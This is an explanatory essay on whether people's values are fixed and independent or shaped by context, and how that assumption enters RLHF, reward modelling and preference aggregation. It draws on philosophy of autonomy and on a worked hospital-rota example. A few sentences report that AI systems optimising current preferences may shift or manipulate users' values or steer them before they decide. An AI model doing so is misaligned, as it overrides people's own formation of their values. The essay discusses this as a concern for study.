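# Are Stakeholder Values Independent and Fixed, or Shaped by Context? The Question in AI Value Alignment

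## What it means to treat values as independent and fixed

Value alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research on making AI systems behave in line with what people consider important or good. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of steady publication on it to about 2015. The subject became commercially important with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model trained only to continue text will not reliably help anyone, so developers collect people's judgments of its answers and train it towards the ones people judge better.

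Work on AI value alignment needs some account of where people's judgments come from. The usual account is that each person already has values, which exist before anyone asks about them, do not depend on other people's values, and do not change while the machine learns. Critics, many of them from philosophy and the social sciences, answer that people form and revise their values in particular surroundings, and that AI systems are now part of those surroundings. The two sides often fail to address each other's claims, partly because they use the word "values" differently and partly because the usual account combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

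### Values, preferences and stakeholders

A value, such as honesty or health, is something a person considers important or good. It can guide many different choices, and the person can give it as a reason for them. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which a person states or shows by choosing. Someone who values honesty may prefer a blunt review of her manuscript to a flattering one, but we can't infer the value from the preference alone, since another writer may want the blunt review only because it is shorter. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Formally, a preference is just an ordering of two options. Different researchers interpret it as a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgment, but none of these interpretations includes why the person ranks the options that way.

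McKinlay and colleagues place goals between values and preferences. A person forms a goal when a general value meets a particular situation, then ranks options by both the goal and the value. They also found that alignment papers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, applies to AI the distinction that economists and philosophers draw between revealed preferences, which people show in their actual choices, and ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and well informed. Alignment methods mostly collect revealed preferences.

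A stakeholder is anyone who uses, builds, pays for or is affected by an AI system. Patients are stakeholders in a hospital's triage software, for example, even if they never use it. The papers that McKinlay and colleagues read focused mostly on developers and users.

### Four separate claims

Here, values are fixed if they do not change while the AI system learns and acts. They are independent if they do not depend on how or where someone asks about them, on other people's values and norms, or on the system. Any one of these four claims can fail while the other three hold.

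A woman might value adventure over comfort at 25 and the reverse at 60. If she would have given the same answer to anyone who asked at either age, and neither friends nor software caused the change, her values lack only stability over time. McKinlay and colleagues give the example of a social media user who first wants entertainment but later wants to protect her mental health by scrolling less. The recommender then no longer suits her, although it works exactly as before.

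A shopper who picks mince labelled 80 per cent lean over an identical pack labelled 20 per cent fat will switch packs if the labels are swapped a minute later. His preference depends on how the seller describes the mince, even though his tastes have had no time to change, nobody has influenced him and no AI is involved. Setting can matter as much as wording. In another of McKinlay and colleagues' examples, a care robot moves from a patient to a nurse or a relative in the next room, and may need to act on quite different values there.

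A person's values can depend on other people and still be stable. A father choosing between two towns will prefer whichever one his daughter would be happier in. He has felt this way for years and says so however anyone asks, but nobody could say which town he prefers without knowing where she would be happier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this kind of influence constitutive, because concern for the other person is part of what he wants. They contrast it with instrumental influence, such as following a social norm because it is convenient.

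The last claim, independence from the AI system, is the hardest to isolate, because a system that influences people's values usually changes them over time as well. But values can stay fixed and still depend on the system. For example, a man's taste in music might stay the same all year only because his streaming service plays only the kind of music he already likes, when it would have changed if he had chosen the songs himself.

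These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A developer can handle ordinary change over time by collecting new judgments and retraining. If the system itself caused the change, the new judgments will reflect its influence, and the developer will be treating that influence as the user's own wish. Retraining more often also doesn't help when the wording of a question decides the answer.

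### Where the claims enter reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rated higher. It is the most prominent alignment method for language models, and it has three stages.

Developers begin by collecting comparisons, in which a rater follows written instructions to mark the better of two answers the model produced to the same prompt. The developer then takes this choice as a sign of what people want in other settings, which assumes that their values are independent of how they are elicited. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that raters usually answer a much narrower question, such as how well each text follows the instructions in the prompt. They argue that such answers can guide a system reasonably well within the task, but are unlikely to carry over to other contexts and do not amount to a judgment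 of what is good for the rater overall.

The developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that turns the comparisons into a score for each output. To get from choices to scores they need a theory of how people choose, and the usual one is Boltzmann rationality: the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility to that person, multiplied by a constant β that measures how consistently the person picks the better option. For two answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), this gives

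P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

When β is zero, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. When β is large, the rater picks the higher-scoring answer almost every time. With β at 1, an answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable under this formula.

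In its basic form, the reward function takes only the prompt and the answer as input. Because it doesn't include the date, a comparison from January and one from June are treated as noisy measurements of the same quantity, which assumes that values are stable over time. The function also doesn't include what other people want or approve of. Developers combine many raters' comparisons into one score as though each rater had reported a private quantity, which assumes that each person's values are independent of other people's. Both omissions can be avoided. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to models in which one person's utility includes a weighted share of another's, and to reward functions that vary with context.

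In the optimisation stage, developers adjust the language model to produce answers with higher predicted scores. Here they presume that users' values are independent of the AI system. The calculation treats the scores as an external target and has no term for the chance that a year of conversation with the model will change what its users rate highly. While the reward model stays frozen, it does not record any such change. When developers gather new ratings from the same users and train again, any influence the earlier model had on those users enters the training data. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model but train on the same kind of comparison and still assume that a reward function describes what people want.

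### How widely the field makes the assumption

Two literature reviews have examined what alignment researchers take for granted. Such reviews can establish what researchers assume, but not whether people's values are fixed or independent.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, started from four heavily cited papers on training models from human preferences or feedback. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these, sorted them by citation count, and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two of five co-authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. The table gives the results most relevant to fixed and independent values, and how often the annotators agreed.

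| Question about each paper | Result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does it define or describe values? | 79% do not | 75% |
| Does it treat values as measurable? | 90% do | 89% |
| Does it work with preferences or with principles? | 82% use preferences to stand in for values; 9% use principles | 86% |
| Does it maximise a utility function? | 87% do, openly or implicitly | 84% |
| Does it name the people whose values count? | 91% name no specific group | 80% |
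| Are values static or dynamic? | 53% treat them as static | 51% |

The finding on static values bears most directly on the question, but it is also the least reliable. Annotators agreed on it barely half the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.13 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The paper reports overall agreement of around 85%, but the 15 figures it lists average about 70%. Its definition of "static" also covers papers that leave change in values unexplained, so some of the 53% may not have addressed the question at all. It defines "dynamic" values as those that change over time or between situations, which merges two of the four claims. The result is good evidence that many authors ignore change in values, but much weaker evidence that half the field believes values never change.

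The review offers less evidence for the other two claims. Smart and colleagues report that most papers looked for values in individuals rather than communities, though annotators agreed on that question only 61% of the time. They did not ask whether authors considered an AI system's effect on people's values. The result on preferences is firmer, but it partly reflects the sampling, because a collection built from four papers on learning from human feedback will contain many papers about preferences. Some of those authors acknowledged the limits. Smart and colleagues quote the OpenAI team that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, who wrote that their procedure matched the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

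McKinlay and colleagues searched more broadly, using Scopus, a database of academic publications, to find 734 English-language computer science papers published up to November 2023. Screening left 128, and the bibliographies of those papers added 44 more, for a total of 172. One coder labelled passages in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions, developing themes from the text instead of starting with a fixed list of questions, and then coded 85 of the papers in full. With only one coder, there was no way to measure agreement between coders. The researchers also acknowledge that both their perspective and the literature they reviewed are largely Western.

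McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers in the field discuss change in values but seldom build for it. The topic came up often enough to form its own category, and some authors cited AI's possible effect on human values as a reason for doing alignment research at all. Yet the typical study aligned just two agents, at least one of which usually had a static policy, meaning an unchanging rule for choosing actions. A researcher can make this simplification about behaviour without believing that values are fixed. McKinlay and colleagues use the term "value calibration" for checking a running system against its stakeholders' current values and correcting it, and they found that researchers had neglected this too. Their search predates most of the work on aligning large language models, and Smart and colleagues' sample stops in 2024, so neither review covers the most recent research.

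### The case for the assumption

The most practical reason to assume that values are fixed and independent is that they are very hard to learn otherwise. Suppose a developer collects 1,200 comparisons from one user over a year. If her values stay the same, the developer can use all 1,200 to estimate the same scores, but if they change every month, only about 100 are evidence of her current scores.

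Ambiguity is a worse problem than a shortage of data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this ambiguity well, though they criticize the assumption of stable preferences. If a person buys ten apples and then two oranges, a modeller who sets no limits on her possible preferences cannot distinguish the sensible explanation that she likes apples better from the degenerate one that she wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. If her tastes can also change between purchases, even more explanations fit. The modeller has to rule most of them out in advance, and assuming stable preferences is a simple way to do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also grant that reward functions are useful because they are compact. A full list of a person's comparisons between possible futures would be enormous and would give little guidance in a new situation. These are reasons to start from a simple model even if it is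 false.

The assumption that values are independent and fixed is close to true for some tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat preferences as static and unaffected by other people when a system deals with someone only briefly and the interaction can be separated from its wider social setting. They also observe that people generally know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort when buying groceries, planning a trip or doing mathematics homework. The values of a whole society tend to change slowly, over years, decades or even centuries according to McKinlay and colleagues, who cite duelling, once the accepted answer to an insult and now illegal in many countries. Software that books a flight can safely ignore such changes. But even in a brief interaction, the wording of a question can change a person's answer. And a general-purpose assistant that one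 person uses for months, across work and private life, does not meet the conditions Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe.

Economists have a more ambitious defence. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar across people. Their reason was largely methodological. Anyone can explain any behaviour by saying that tastes changed, so the explanation rules nothing out, whereas an economist who holds tastes constant has to find a change in prices, incomes or experience that others can check. In one of their examples, a person who listens to a lot of music comes to want more, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker argued that the listener has built up a skill, so an hour of listening yields more appreciation than before, while the underlying taste for music stays the same. They explained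 addiction, custom, advertising and fashion similarly.

This defence helps AI developers less than it seems to. The tastes that Stigler and Becker held constant were for basic things such as health or the enjoyment of music. Demand for particular goods could change freely, and the theory was meant to explain those changes. A reward model scores particular answers from a chatbot, which are much more like goods than like basic tastes, so one could accept the whole 1977 paper and still expect last year's scores to be wrong. Some machine learning models are closer to the theory. They assume that people have a true set of preferences that they discover only gradually, and the AI system is designed to pursue what people would want once they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution, which works as long as people change only by learning.

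There is also a moral argument that taking users' values as given guards against paternalism. A designer who regards a user's wishes as the product of advertising or upbringing has a ready excuse for overruling them. Economists who measure welfare by the satisfaction of preferences similarly leave the judgment to the individual. The worry about paternalism is justified because nobody has an agreed test for telling legitimate changes in a person's values from illegitimate ones, and whoever supplied the test would hold considerable power over users. But strict obedience can also serve users badly. McKinlay and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Milli and others in which people gave imperfect orders, and artificial agents that tried to serve the underlying preferences did better than agents that simply obeyed. That advantage depends on the agent identifying those preferences correctly.

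However, the argument from paternalism supports deferring to what people want, which doesn't require their wants to be fixed. A developer can treat a user as the authority on her own values this year and ask her again next year. Assuming that her answer will stay the same may even leave her less protected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system which optimises for a person's current preferences may shift or manipulate them, and a developer who assumes that preferences are fixed has no reason to check for this.

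## Philosophical arguments that people and their surroundings form values

The practical reasons for assuming that values are fixed and independent could still hold even if the assumption were proved false. Philosophical critics instead ask what values are and where they come from. Some argue that a value has no definite content apart from the situation of the person who holds it. Others argue that relationships are part of what people value, or that people deliberately remake their own values. All of these critics rely on reasoning and examples rather than measurement, so the strength of their arguments depends on their premises.

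### Situated values

Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, start from feminist epistemology, a branch of philosophy concerned with how gender norms and gendered experience affect what people come to know. Philosophers in this tradition, such as Donna Haraway and Sandra Harding, hold that knowledge always comes from someone in a particular position, and that people at the margins of a society notice things others miss. Arzberger and colleagues extend the idea from knowledge to values. They define a situation as a combination of the user (her experiences and mood), the AI system (its tone and interface) and the context (culture, friends, religion, money and much else) at one point in time. Set out as premises and conclusion, their argument is roughly this:

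1. A person's situation affects how she interprets a value, what she has to do to live up to it, and how she ranks it against other values.
2. A value can't guide an AI system until someone has settled those three things.
3. So nobody can fully specify, before a situation arises, the value that should guide the system in it.

Hate speech is their running example. Two groups may both oppose it, yet when someone posts that immigrants are to blame for all the country's problems, one group sees scapegoating and the other sees political opinion or understandable frustration. Moderators also have to act on the value in different ways. They can spot a racial slur by the word itself, but have to read for meaning when a politely worded post suggests that certain people don't belong in the community. And people who agree that a post is hateful may still disagree about whether removing it is worth restricting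 free speech.

The fact that a value requires different things in different contexts does little to support the conclusion. Arzberger and colleagues use the example of the philosopher John Rawls's conception of fairness, on which a fair arrangement makes the worst-off people as well off as possible. They write that this means, above all, not lending to people who can't repay and will sink into debt in the case of loan-approval software, and not missing an illness in the case of medical diagnosis. But the value is the same in both cases and only the facts differ. Someone with fixed values would make the same adjustment, much as a person who always wants to stay dry takes an umbrella only when it might rain.

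Differences in interpretation are more fundamental, but most of the examples compare one person or group with another. Two moderators could disagree about the post on immigrants for decades without either changing her mind. Their upbringing might explain the disagreement, which would be a problem for anyone who wanted a single score for the post. But the disagreement would not show that either moderator's values vary with her current situation.

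To show that, Arzberger and colleagues need a case in which one person judges differently as her situation changes, and they come close to giving one. A rater asks a chatbot how to deal with stress and compares two replies, one practical and one sympathetic. She picks the sympathetic reply because she is under acute stress, and the developers' reward model then favours sympathy for everybody, including people who need practical advice. The case is hypothetical, and a defender of fixed values could reply that the rater had a stable rule all along, sympathy when distressed and advice otherwise, which the developers missed because they didn't record her mood.

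Whether that answer works in general depends on how many features of a situation matter. Arzberger and colleagues say the number is close to infinite, and that a value's concrete content emerges only as people meet particular cases. This is plausible for hard cases, but much less so for routine ones such as slurs. A moderator who has dealt only with slurs may have no view about a comedian who mocks his own minority until she has to rule on him, and no amount of data on her earlier decisions would reveal one. Arzberger and colleagues also concede that situations have a lot in common, that factors such as culture and location often pick out groups with shared values, and that nobody needs to treat every situation individually. This makes their programme workable, but it also supports the opposing view, since a developer who recorded those few factors could capture much of the variation with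 a fixed rule.

They also accept that situated values need a normative basis, a standard of what is right. Without one, the opinion that blaming immigrants is harmless would be just another situated reading. Their example is act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that creates the most happiness overall. But if that standard holds in every situation, at least one value is not situated. If people may also interpret happiness according to their situations, they can't use the standard to settle their disputes. Arzberger and colleagues leave this problem open.

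The theory of knowledge that Arzberger and colleagues start from also does not establish their conclusion about values, because a person's position may affect what she notices about her own values without affecting the values themselves. They recommend guided reflection to help people become conscious of their situated values, which makes more sense if those values already exist. Their argument is strongest against the assumption that it makes no difference how or where someone asks people about their values, since the stressed rater's choice is weak evidence of what she would want on a calmer day.

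### Relationships as part of what people value

Feminist philosophers have long objected to the "atomistic self", a picture of the person that leaves out social relations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, many of them now defend relational autonomy, a family of accounts of self-government that start from people's social and historical circumstances. Annette Baier calls people "second persons" because others formed and cared for them first. Jennifer Nedelsky argues that people become able to govern themselves through relationships with parents, teachers and friends rather than isolation.

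These are claims about causes, and a believer in independent values can accept them. A woman who learned honesty from her grandmother may now value it regardless of what her grandmother thinks. A more troubling argument for that believer concerns what values consist of. Some things people value, such as a friendship or a marriage, are partly made up of other people's attitudes. Nobody can say what it is to value such a thing, or whether it is going well, without mentioning those attitudes, so some values are not independent of other people. A violinist in a string quartet may want above all for the four players to reach a reading of the piece they all believe in. If asked how she wanted the slow movement to go, leaving aside the other players' convictions, she might have no answer.

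How much this proves depends on what "independent" means. The father's preference between the two towns depends on his daughter's circumstances, but his concern for her happiness doesn't. The violinist's case shows a stronger dependence, because she can't have what she values unless the other players want it too. Even so, she could hold that value for her whole career, so the argument doesn't show that values change over time.

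Philosophers of autonomy sometimes call their own accounts "constitutive" too, but they mean that social conditions are part of what autonomy is, not that relationships constitute a person's values. Marina Oshana argues that a slave is not autonomous, even if her mind is sound, because autonomy requires actual power over the direction of one's life. But she could hold the same values before and after her release, so Oshana could be right about autonomy even if relationships don't constitute anyone's values.

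Ubuntu, an ethical tradition of southern Africa, connects the person to others even more closely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hunhu/Ubuntu in the Traditional Thought of Southern Africa* gives its central maxim as *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". *African communalism, persons, and the case of non human animals* quotes the philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, who described the African "we" as thoroughly fused rather than a mere sum of individuals. Some defenders present Ubuntu as a rival to Western ethics in general. Hofmeyr (2025) cites Mangena's argument that southern Africa should use it instead of virtue ethics, duty-based ethics or utilitarianism, because all three put the individual at the centre.

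*African Ethics*, an overview of sub-Saharan moral thought, separates two claims in the maxim. The first, which is factual or perhaps metaphysical, is that people need others to exist. The second, which is moral, is that a person's basic aim should be to become a complete person. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The African Ethic of Ubuntu* (2019) explains that people do this by relating to others, and that someone who lives badly has failed to develop the valuable parts of human nature.

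The moral claim doesn't follow from the factual one. Everyone needs other people to survive infancy, and some people still grow up to value solitude. Even if the moral claim is true, it does little to support the view that values are whatever a context produces. As 1000-Word Philosophy points out, the ethic doesn't focus on pleasure or satisfaction, so a contented recluse may be living badly even if he prefers to be alone. On this reading, Ubuntu rejects the independence of persons but gives everyone the same aim. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2022) appeals to feminist and Ubuntu philosophy in calling for a relational approach to AI, and holds that what is right depends on the dynamics of the situation. That view fits situated values better than it fits an ethic with a common aim.

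Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, apply a relational view of the self to generative AI. They understand the self as a continuing process of interaction, and preferences and interests as products of that process, not basic parts of the self. People also interact with technology, so an assistant that suggests a user's emails and books her restaurants takes part in the process. Schiller and colleagues add that the relational view is compatible with individuality and explains what makes it possible. But they define the self as relational from the outset, and only observation, not a definition, can show how much an actual assistant changes anyone's preferences.

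### Writing other people into the utility function

An individualist can accept most of the relational argument and still give each person a separate utility function, by making that function depend on other people. Some of the models that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe include utility functions of this kind.

Suppose two sisters, Ada and Bea, are choosing a flat to share. Let x_A stand for how well a flat suits Ada if we leave Bea out of account, and x_B for how well it suits Bea if we leave out Ada. Each sister also gives half weight to how the other fares overall:

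u_A = x_A + 0.5u_B

u_B = x_B + 0.5u_A

Substituting Bea's equation into Ada's gives u_A = x_A + 0.5x_B + 0.25u_A, so Ada's full utility is u_A = (x_A + 0.5x_B) / 0.75. The same method gives Bea's full utility.

| Flat | Ada's own payoff | Bea's own payoff | Ada's full utility | Bea's full utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the river | 6 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| By the station | 4 | 5 | 8.67 | 9.33 |

Ada would choose the river, 6 against 4, if she considered only her own payoff, but her concern for Bea makes her prefer the station, 8.67 against 8. If we replace the 0.5 in both equations with a weight w, Ada compares 6 with 4 + 5w, so she prefers the station whenever w is above 0.4. The weights have to stay below 1, because at 1 each sister's satisfaction would keep raising the other's without limit and the equations would have no solution.

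This reply has the advantage of explaining how preferences can change while values stay the same. If Bea takes a new job and the station flat is now worth only 3 to her, Ada's full utility for it drops to 7.33 and she switches to the river flat, although her own payoffs and her concern for Bea haven't changed. A system that had learned Ada's utility function and kept up with Bea's circumstances would predict the switch, while one that had recorded only "Ada prefers the station" would now be wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that modellers can also make utility depend on social and moral norms, so the reply isn't limited to affection between individuals.

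They object that such models still risk treating the resulting preferences as basic, when the important question may be whether the values and norms behind them are influencing the person appropriately. A well-known example by the philosopher Thomas Hill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the problem. His Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and willingly moves to a new city for his job, counting her own friendships as insignificant. Suppose she gives his payoff 0.9 times the weight of her own. Offered a choice between 6 for herself with nothing for him, and 1 for herself with 6 for him, she takes the option that favours him, 6.4 against 6. The mother of a sick child might have the same weight and make the same choice. Many people would want to question the wife further before acting on her preference, but would see no need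 to question the mother. An AI system that had only these weights and choices would have no reason to treat the two women differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would look instead to the reasons behind each preference, and they propose aligning AI assistants with standards for an assistant's role.

The formula also assumes that each person has a payoff of her own, separate from any concern for others. That is reasonable for flats. But Hill's wife tends not to form interests of her own, so it is unclear what her payoff would measure, and the violinist has no private view of the slow movement to enter into the formula. Menkiti's fused "we" is not a weighted sum of separate payoffs either. The individualist can respond by assigning utility directly to whole outcomes, such as "the four players agree". This will nearly always work, because a utility function can represent almost any consistent ranking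 of outcomes. For the same reason, the existence of such a function is no evidence that the values behind it are individual.

### People who change their own values

Social influence is only part of the case against fixed values, because people also change their values on purpose. The argument has two premises: people sometimes acquire a value through a commitment, long practice or choosing a new way of life, and the new value is not always one they already held and have only now discovered. If both are true, a person's future values sometimes do not yet exist for an AI system to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention someone who practises an art form in order to appreciate it better. Three philosophers have developed versions of the argument in more detail.

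Ruth Chang considers hard choices, such as whether to pursue a career in law or in music. A person may find neither career better without finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would decide the matter, but she remains just as undecided. Chang argues that when a person's reasons don't settle a choice, she can commit herself to one option and thereby give herself a new reason to choose it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such cases preferential gaps and cite empirical work that found people have them. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. An AI system that must score every option will rank the two anyway, and may then steer a person towards one before she has formed a preference.

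L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) considers choices such as whether to have a child. A person can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her, and the experience may change what she cares about. Her current preferences are therefore a poor guide to how she will judge her life later, and she can't consult the later ones because she doesn't have them yet. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) concerns slower changes. A student who takes a music appreciation class doesn't yet love the music as her teacher does. She dimly senses that something in it is worth loving, and works towards a value she only partly understands.

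A defender of fixed values will argue that the underlying values never changed. Perhaps the new parent always wanted a meaningful life, and the music student always wanted to broaden her mind. Perhaps the would-be lawyer doesn't know which career would suit her better. Stigler and Becker explained a growing love of music in a similar way. Such explanations are hard to refute, but the constant value has to be very general to cover both the old life and the new one. An assistant can't work out from "a meaningful life" which career to recommend or which concert to book.

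Aiming at better-informed preferences doesn't help here either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences changed by an act of will or a transformation are different afterwards, but no better informed. Some philosophers would treat a person as a series of selves at different times and combine their preferences. But someone must then decide how much weight to give the past, present and future selves, and the method leaves out the unity that makes them one person.

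The argument has limits. Becoming a parent and choosing a career are rare events, and they don't show whether people's values drift from week to week. People may also form their own values independently of any AI system. But the argument does distinguish changes a person makes from changes that merely happen to her. A music service that plays the student only the pop songs she already likes gets in the way of a change she is trying to make. But she is no longer the one making the change if the service constantly plays her Mahler because its designers think she ought to like him.

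### Whether a value's origin affects its authority

The causal claim that surroundings form values does not imply the normative claim that values formed this way deserve less respect. Knowing that a woman got one of her values from her parents, her church, an advertisement or a chatbot does not settle whether anyone should take it less seriously. Every value has causes, including the value people place on thinking for themselves. If having social causes were enough to discredit a value, all values would be equally discredited, and we would have no guidance about which to follow. In *The metaphysics of relational autonomy*, Holroyd distinguishes the worry that causes in general threaten self-government from the worry that particular social conditions do, especially oppressive ones. Someone who objects to advertising but not to schools has the second worry.

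The origin of an attitude can still be evidence about whether it is justified. Suppose a man distrusts his neighbours because of stories in a pamphlet, then learns that the writer invented them. He should reconsider, because his distrust has no connection with anything the neighbours did. He would not have this reason to reconsider if he distrusted them because they had failed to repay his loans. Something outside him caused his distrust in both cases, but only the unpaid loans are relevant to whether it is justified.

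Philosophers of autonomy have proposed tests for when a value is a person's own, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the main ones. Harry Frankfurt's test is whether she identifies with it wholeheartedly. But a hypnotist could implant both a desire and wholehearted identification with it, and she would still pass. John Christman's test therefore also considers the desire's history. A desire is authentically hers if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how it developed, where alienation means judging the desire badly or reacting to it with negative emotion. A value with social causes can easily pass this test. The test also suits desires that AI systems influence. A user who learns that a video service built up her interest in survivalism to keep her watching might be disgusted, or might be glad to have found the subject.

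Paul Benson objects that the deepest influences are the least likely to fail Christman's test. He describes an eighteen-year-old student with good grades, many friends and an active life who regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so thoroughly that she might not object even if she saw how she came to hold them. The same problem arises when people adjust their preferences to limited or unjust options. It would also arise if an AI assistant influenced its users so slowly that each step felt like their own idea.

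Other philosophers consider what people value, or whether they can still judge their values. Susan Wolf gives the example of JoJo, whose father, a sadistic tyrant, brought him up to share his outlook. JoJo fully endorses his desires, but Wolf argues that he is not free, because his upbringing has undermined his ability to tell right from wrong. This explains why some origins of values matter more than others, since they damage the capacity a person would need to revise her values. However, whoever applies Wolf's test has to decide what is right and wrong, which brings back the worry about paternalism. To limit that power, Uma Narayan would treat a choice as autonomous as long as the person is a normal adult without serious impairment and nobody is literally coercing her. She describes women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know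 that this restricts their education and movement, but they also value the modesty and standing it gives them.

In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) criticizes accounts that make good social conditions part of the definition of autonomy. She argues that, when applied in an unjust society, these accounts recommend actions that reinforce oppression and fail to set limits on paternalism. If women who live under oppression are by definition not autonomous, an official who overrules them can claim that there was no autonomy to violate.

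Philosophers who agree that society forms people can disagree about whose choices deserve deference. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* examines a dispute between Oshana and Andrea Westlund, who each applied a relational theory of autonomy to the case of a "Taliban woman" and reached conflicting conclusions. Oshana holds that a person under severe outside constraints cannot be autonomous. Westlund thinks a woman can be freely committed to norms that subordinate her, as long as she is answerable to other people for that commitment. A developer who wanted to discount a user's values because of their origin would first have to take a side in this dispute.

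## How the assumption misrepresents conflict between stakeholders

When an AI system serves people who want different things, what it should do depends on the kind of disagreement they have. Designers who assume that values are fixed and independent can misjudge the disagreement in three ways. They may treat a real disagreement as random error, overlook a conflict because the people on the losing side have stopped wanting more, or treat a conflict as permanent when a change of rules or resources would end it.

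A hospital ward has 100 nurses, 60 who work days and 40 who work nights. The hospital buys an assistant that drafts the monthly rota. To train it, the developer shows nurses two drafts at a time and asks which they prefer, but doesn't record who gave each answer. There are three types of draft:

- Rota A gives day staff regular weekday hours and scatters the night shifts to fill the gaps.
- Rota B groups the night shifts into blocks with several days off after each, which makes day shifts less regular.
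- Rota C has everyone take turns on days and nights.

Day staff rank the rotas A, B, C. Night staff rank them B, C, A, because even taking turns suits them better than scattered nights. Suppose, for simplicity, that every nurse answers honestly and makes no mistakes.

### Disagreement treated as noise

Developers usually turn comparisons like these into scores with the Bradley–Terry model (Bradley and Terry, 1952), which is equivalent to Boltzmann rationality with β set to 1. The model gives each rota a single score, so any disagreement between nurses has to be treated as chance. Under the model, a 60–40 split for A over B means that A is slightly better and that 40 nurses happened to misjudge it, even though no nurse was in any doubt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that RLHF in general treats raters as interchangeable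 and their conflicting answers as noisy observations of a single truth.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the model learns when the disagreement is real. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's answer but isn't among the model's inputs, such as who the person is, what day of the week it is or which criterion she has in mind. They proved that if people compare every pair of options equally often, and the developer has unlimited data, the model ranks the options by Borda count. This is a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another option. Adding the probabilities instead of averaging them gives the same ranking:

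- B gets 0.4 against A and 1 against C, a total of 1.4.
- A gets 0.6 against B and 0.6 against C, a total of 1.2.
- C gets 0.4 against A and 0 against B, a total of 0.4.

The assistant therefore learns to favour B, although 60 of the 100 nurses prefer A to B.

The mathematics behind this is older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until each option's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. On the ward, scores of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C achieve this, and they imply the following:

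| Comparison | Nurses who prefer the first rota | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The totals are right, but every individual prediction is wrong, and for A against B the model predicts the wrong majority. More data wouldn't help, because no set of three scores can reproduce the percentages in the middle column.

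Including rota C changes the winner, even though every nurse prefers B to C. If the developer had left C out, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. B wins only because it beats C by a wider margin than A does. Whoever chooses the drafts can therefore change the result without changing any nurse's mind. Language models make this problem worse because they often generate many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe how near-copies can distort the learned scores. On the ward, adding a second draft almost identical to C would widen B's lead over A from 0.2 to 0.6.

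The result also depends on how developers clean the data before fitting a model. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the individual answers for each pair with the majority's answer and discard the rest as noise. The winner is then the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, which on the ward is A. If developers keep the individual answers, the same 100 nurses get B.

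B may still be the right choice, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 nurses rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda count favours options that are acceptable to most people over those that divide them, although critics complain that this rewards blandness. Nurses who understood the rule might well vote to use it. But a developer who treats the scores as an estimate of what nurses want has chosen a voting rule without noticing, and so has no reason to ask the nurses whether they accept it.

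Comparisons also leave out how much each nurse cares. Suppose A is worth one point more than B to each day nurse and three points less to each night nurse. Choosing A over B then lowers the ward's total by 60 points (60 × 1 − 40 × 3). If each night nurse loses only one point, choosing A raises the total by 20. The comparisons are identical in both cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average utility from such data. Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. The majority gain a little, and poorer students lose information they need. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving strong preferences full weight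 is also risky, because a small group with extreme wishes could then dominate.

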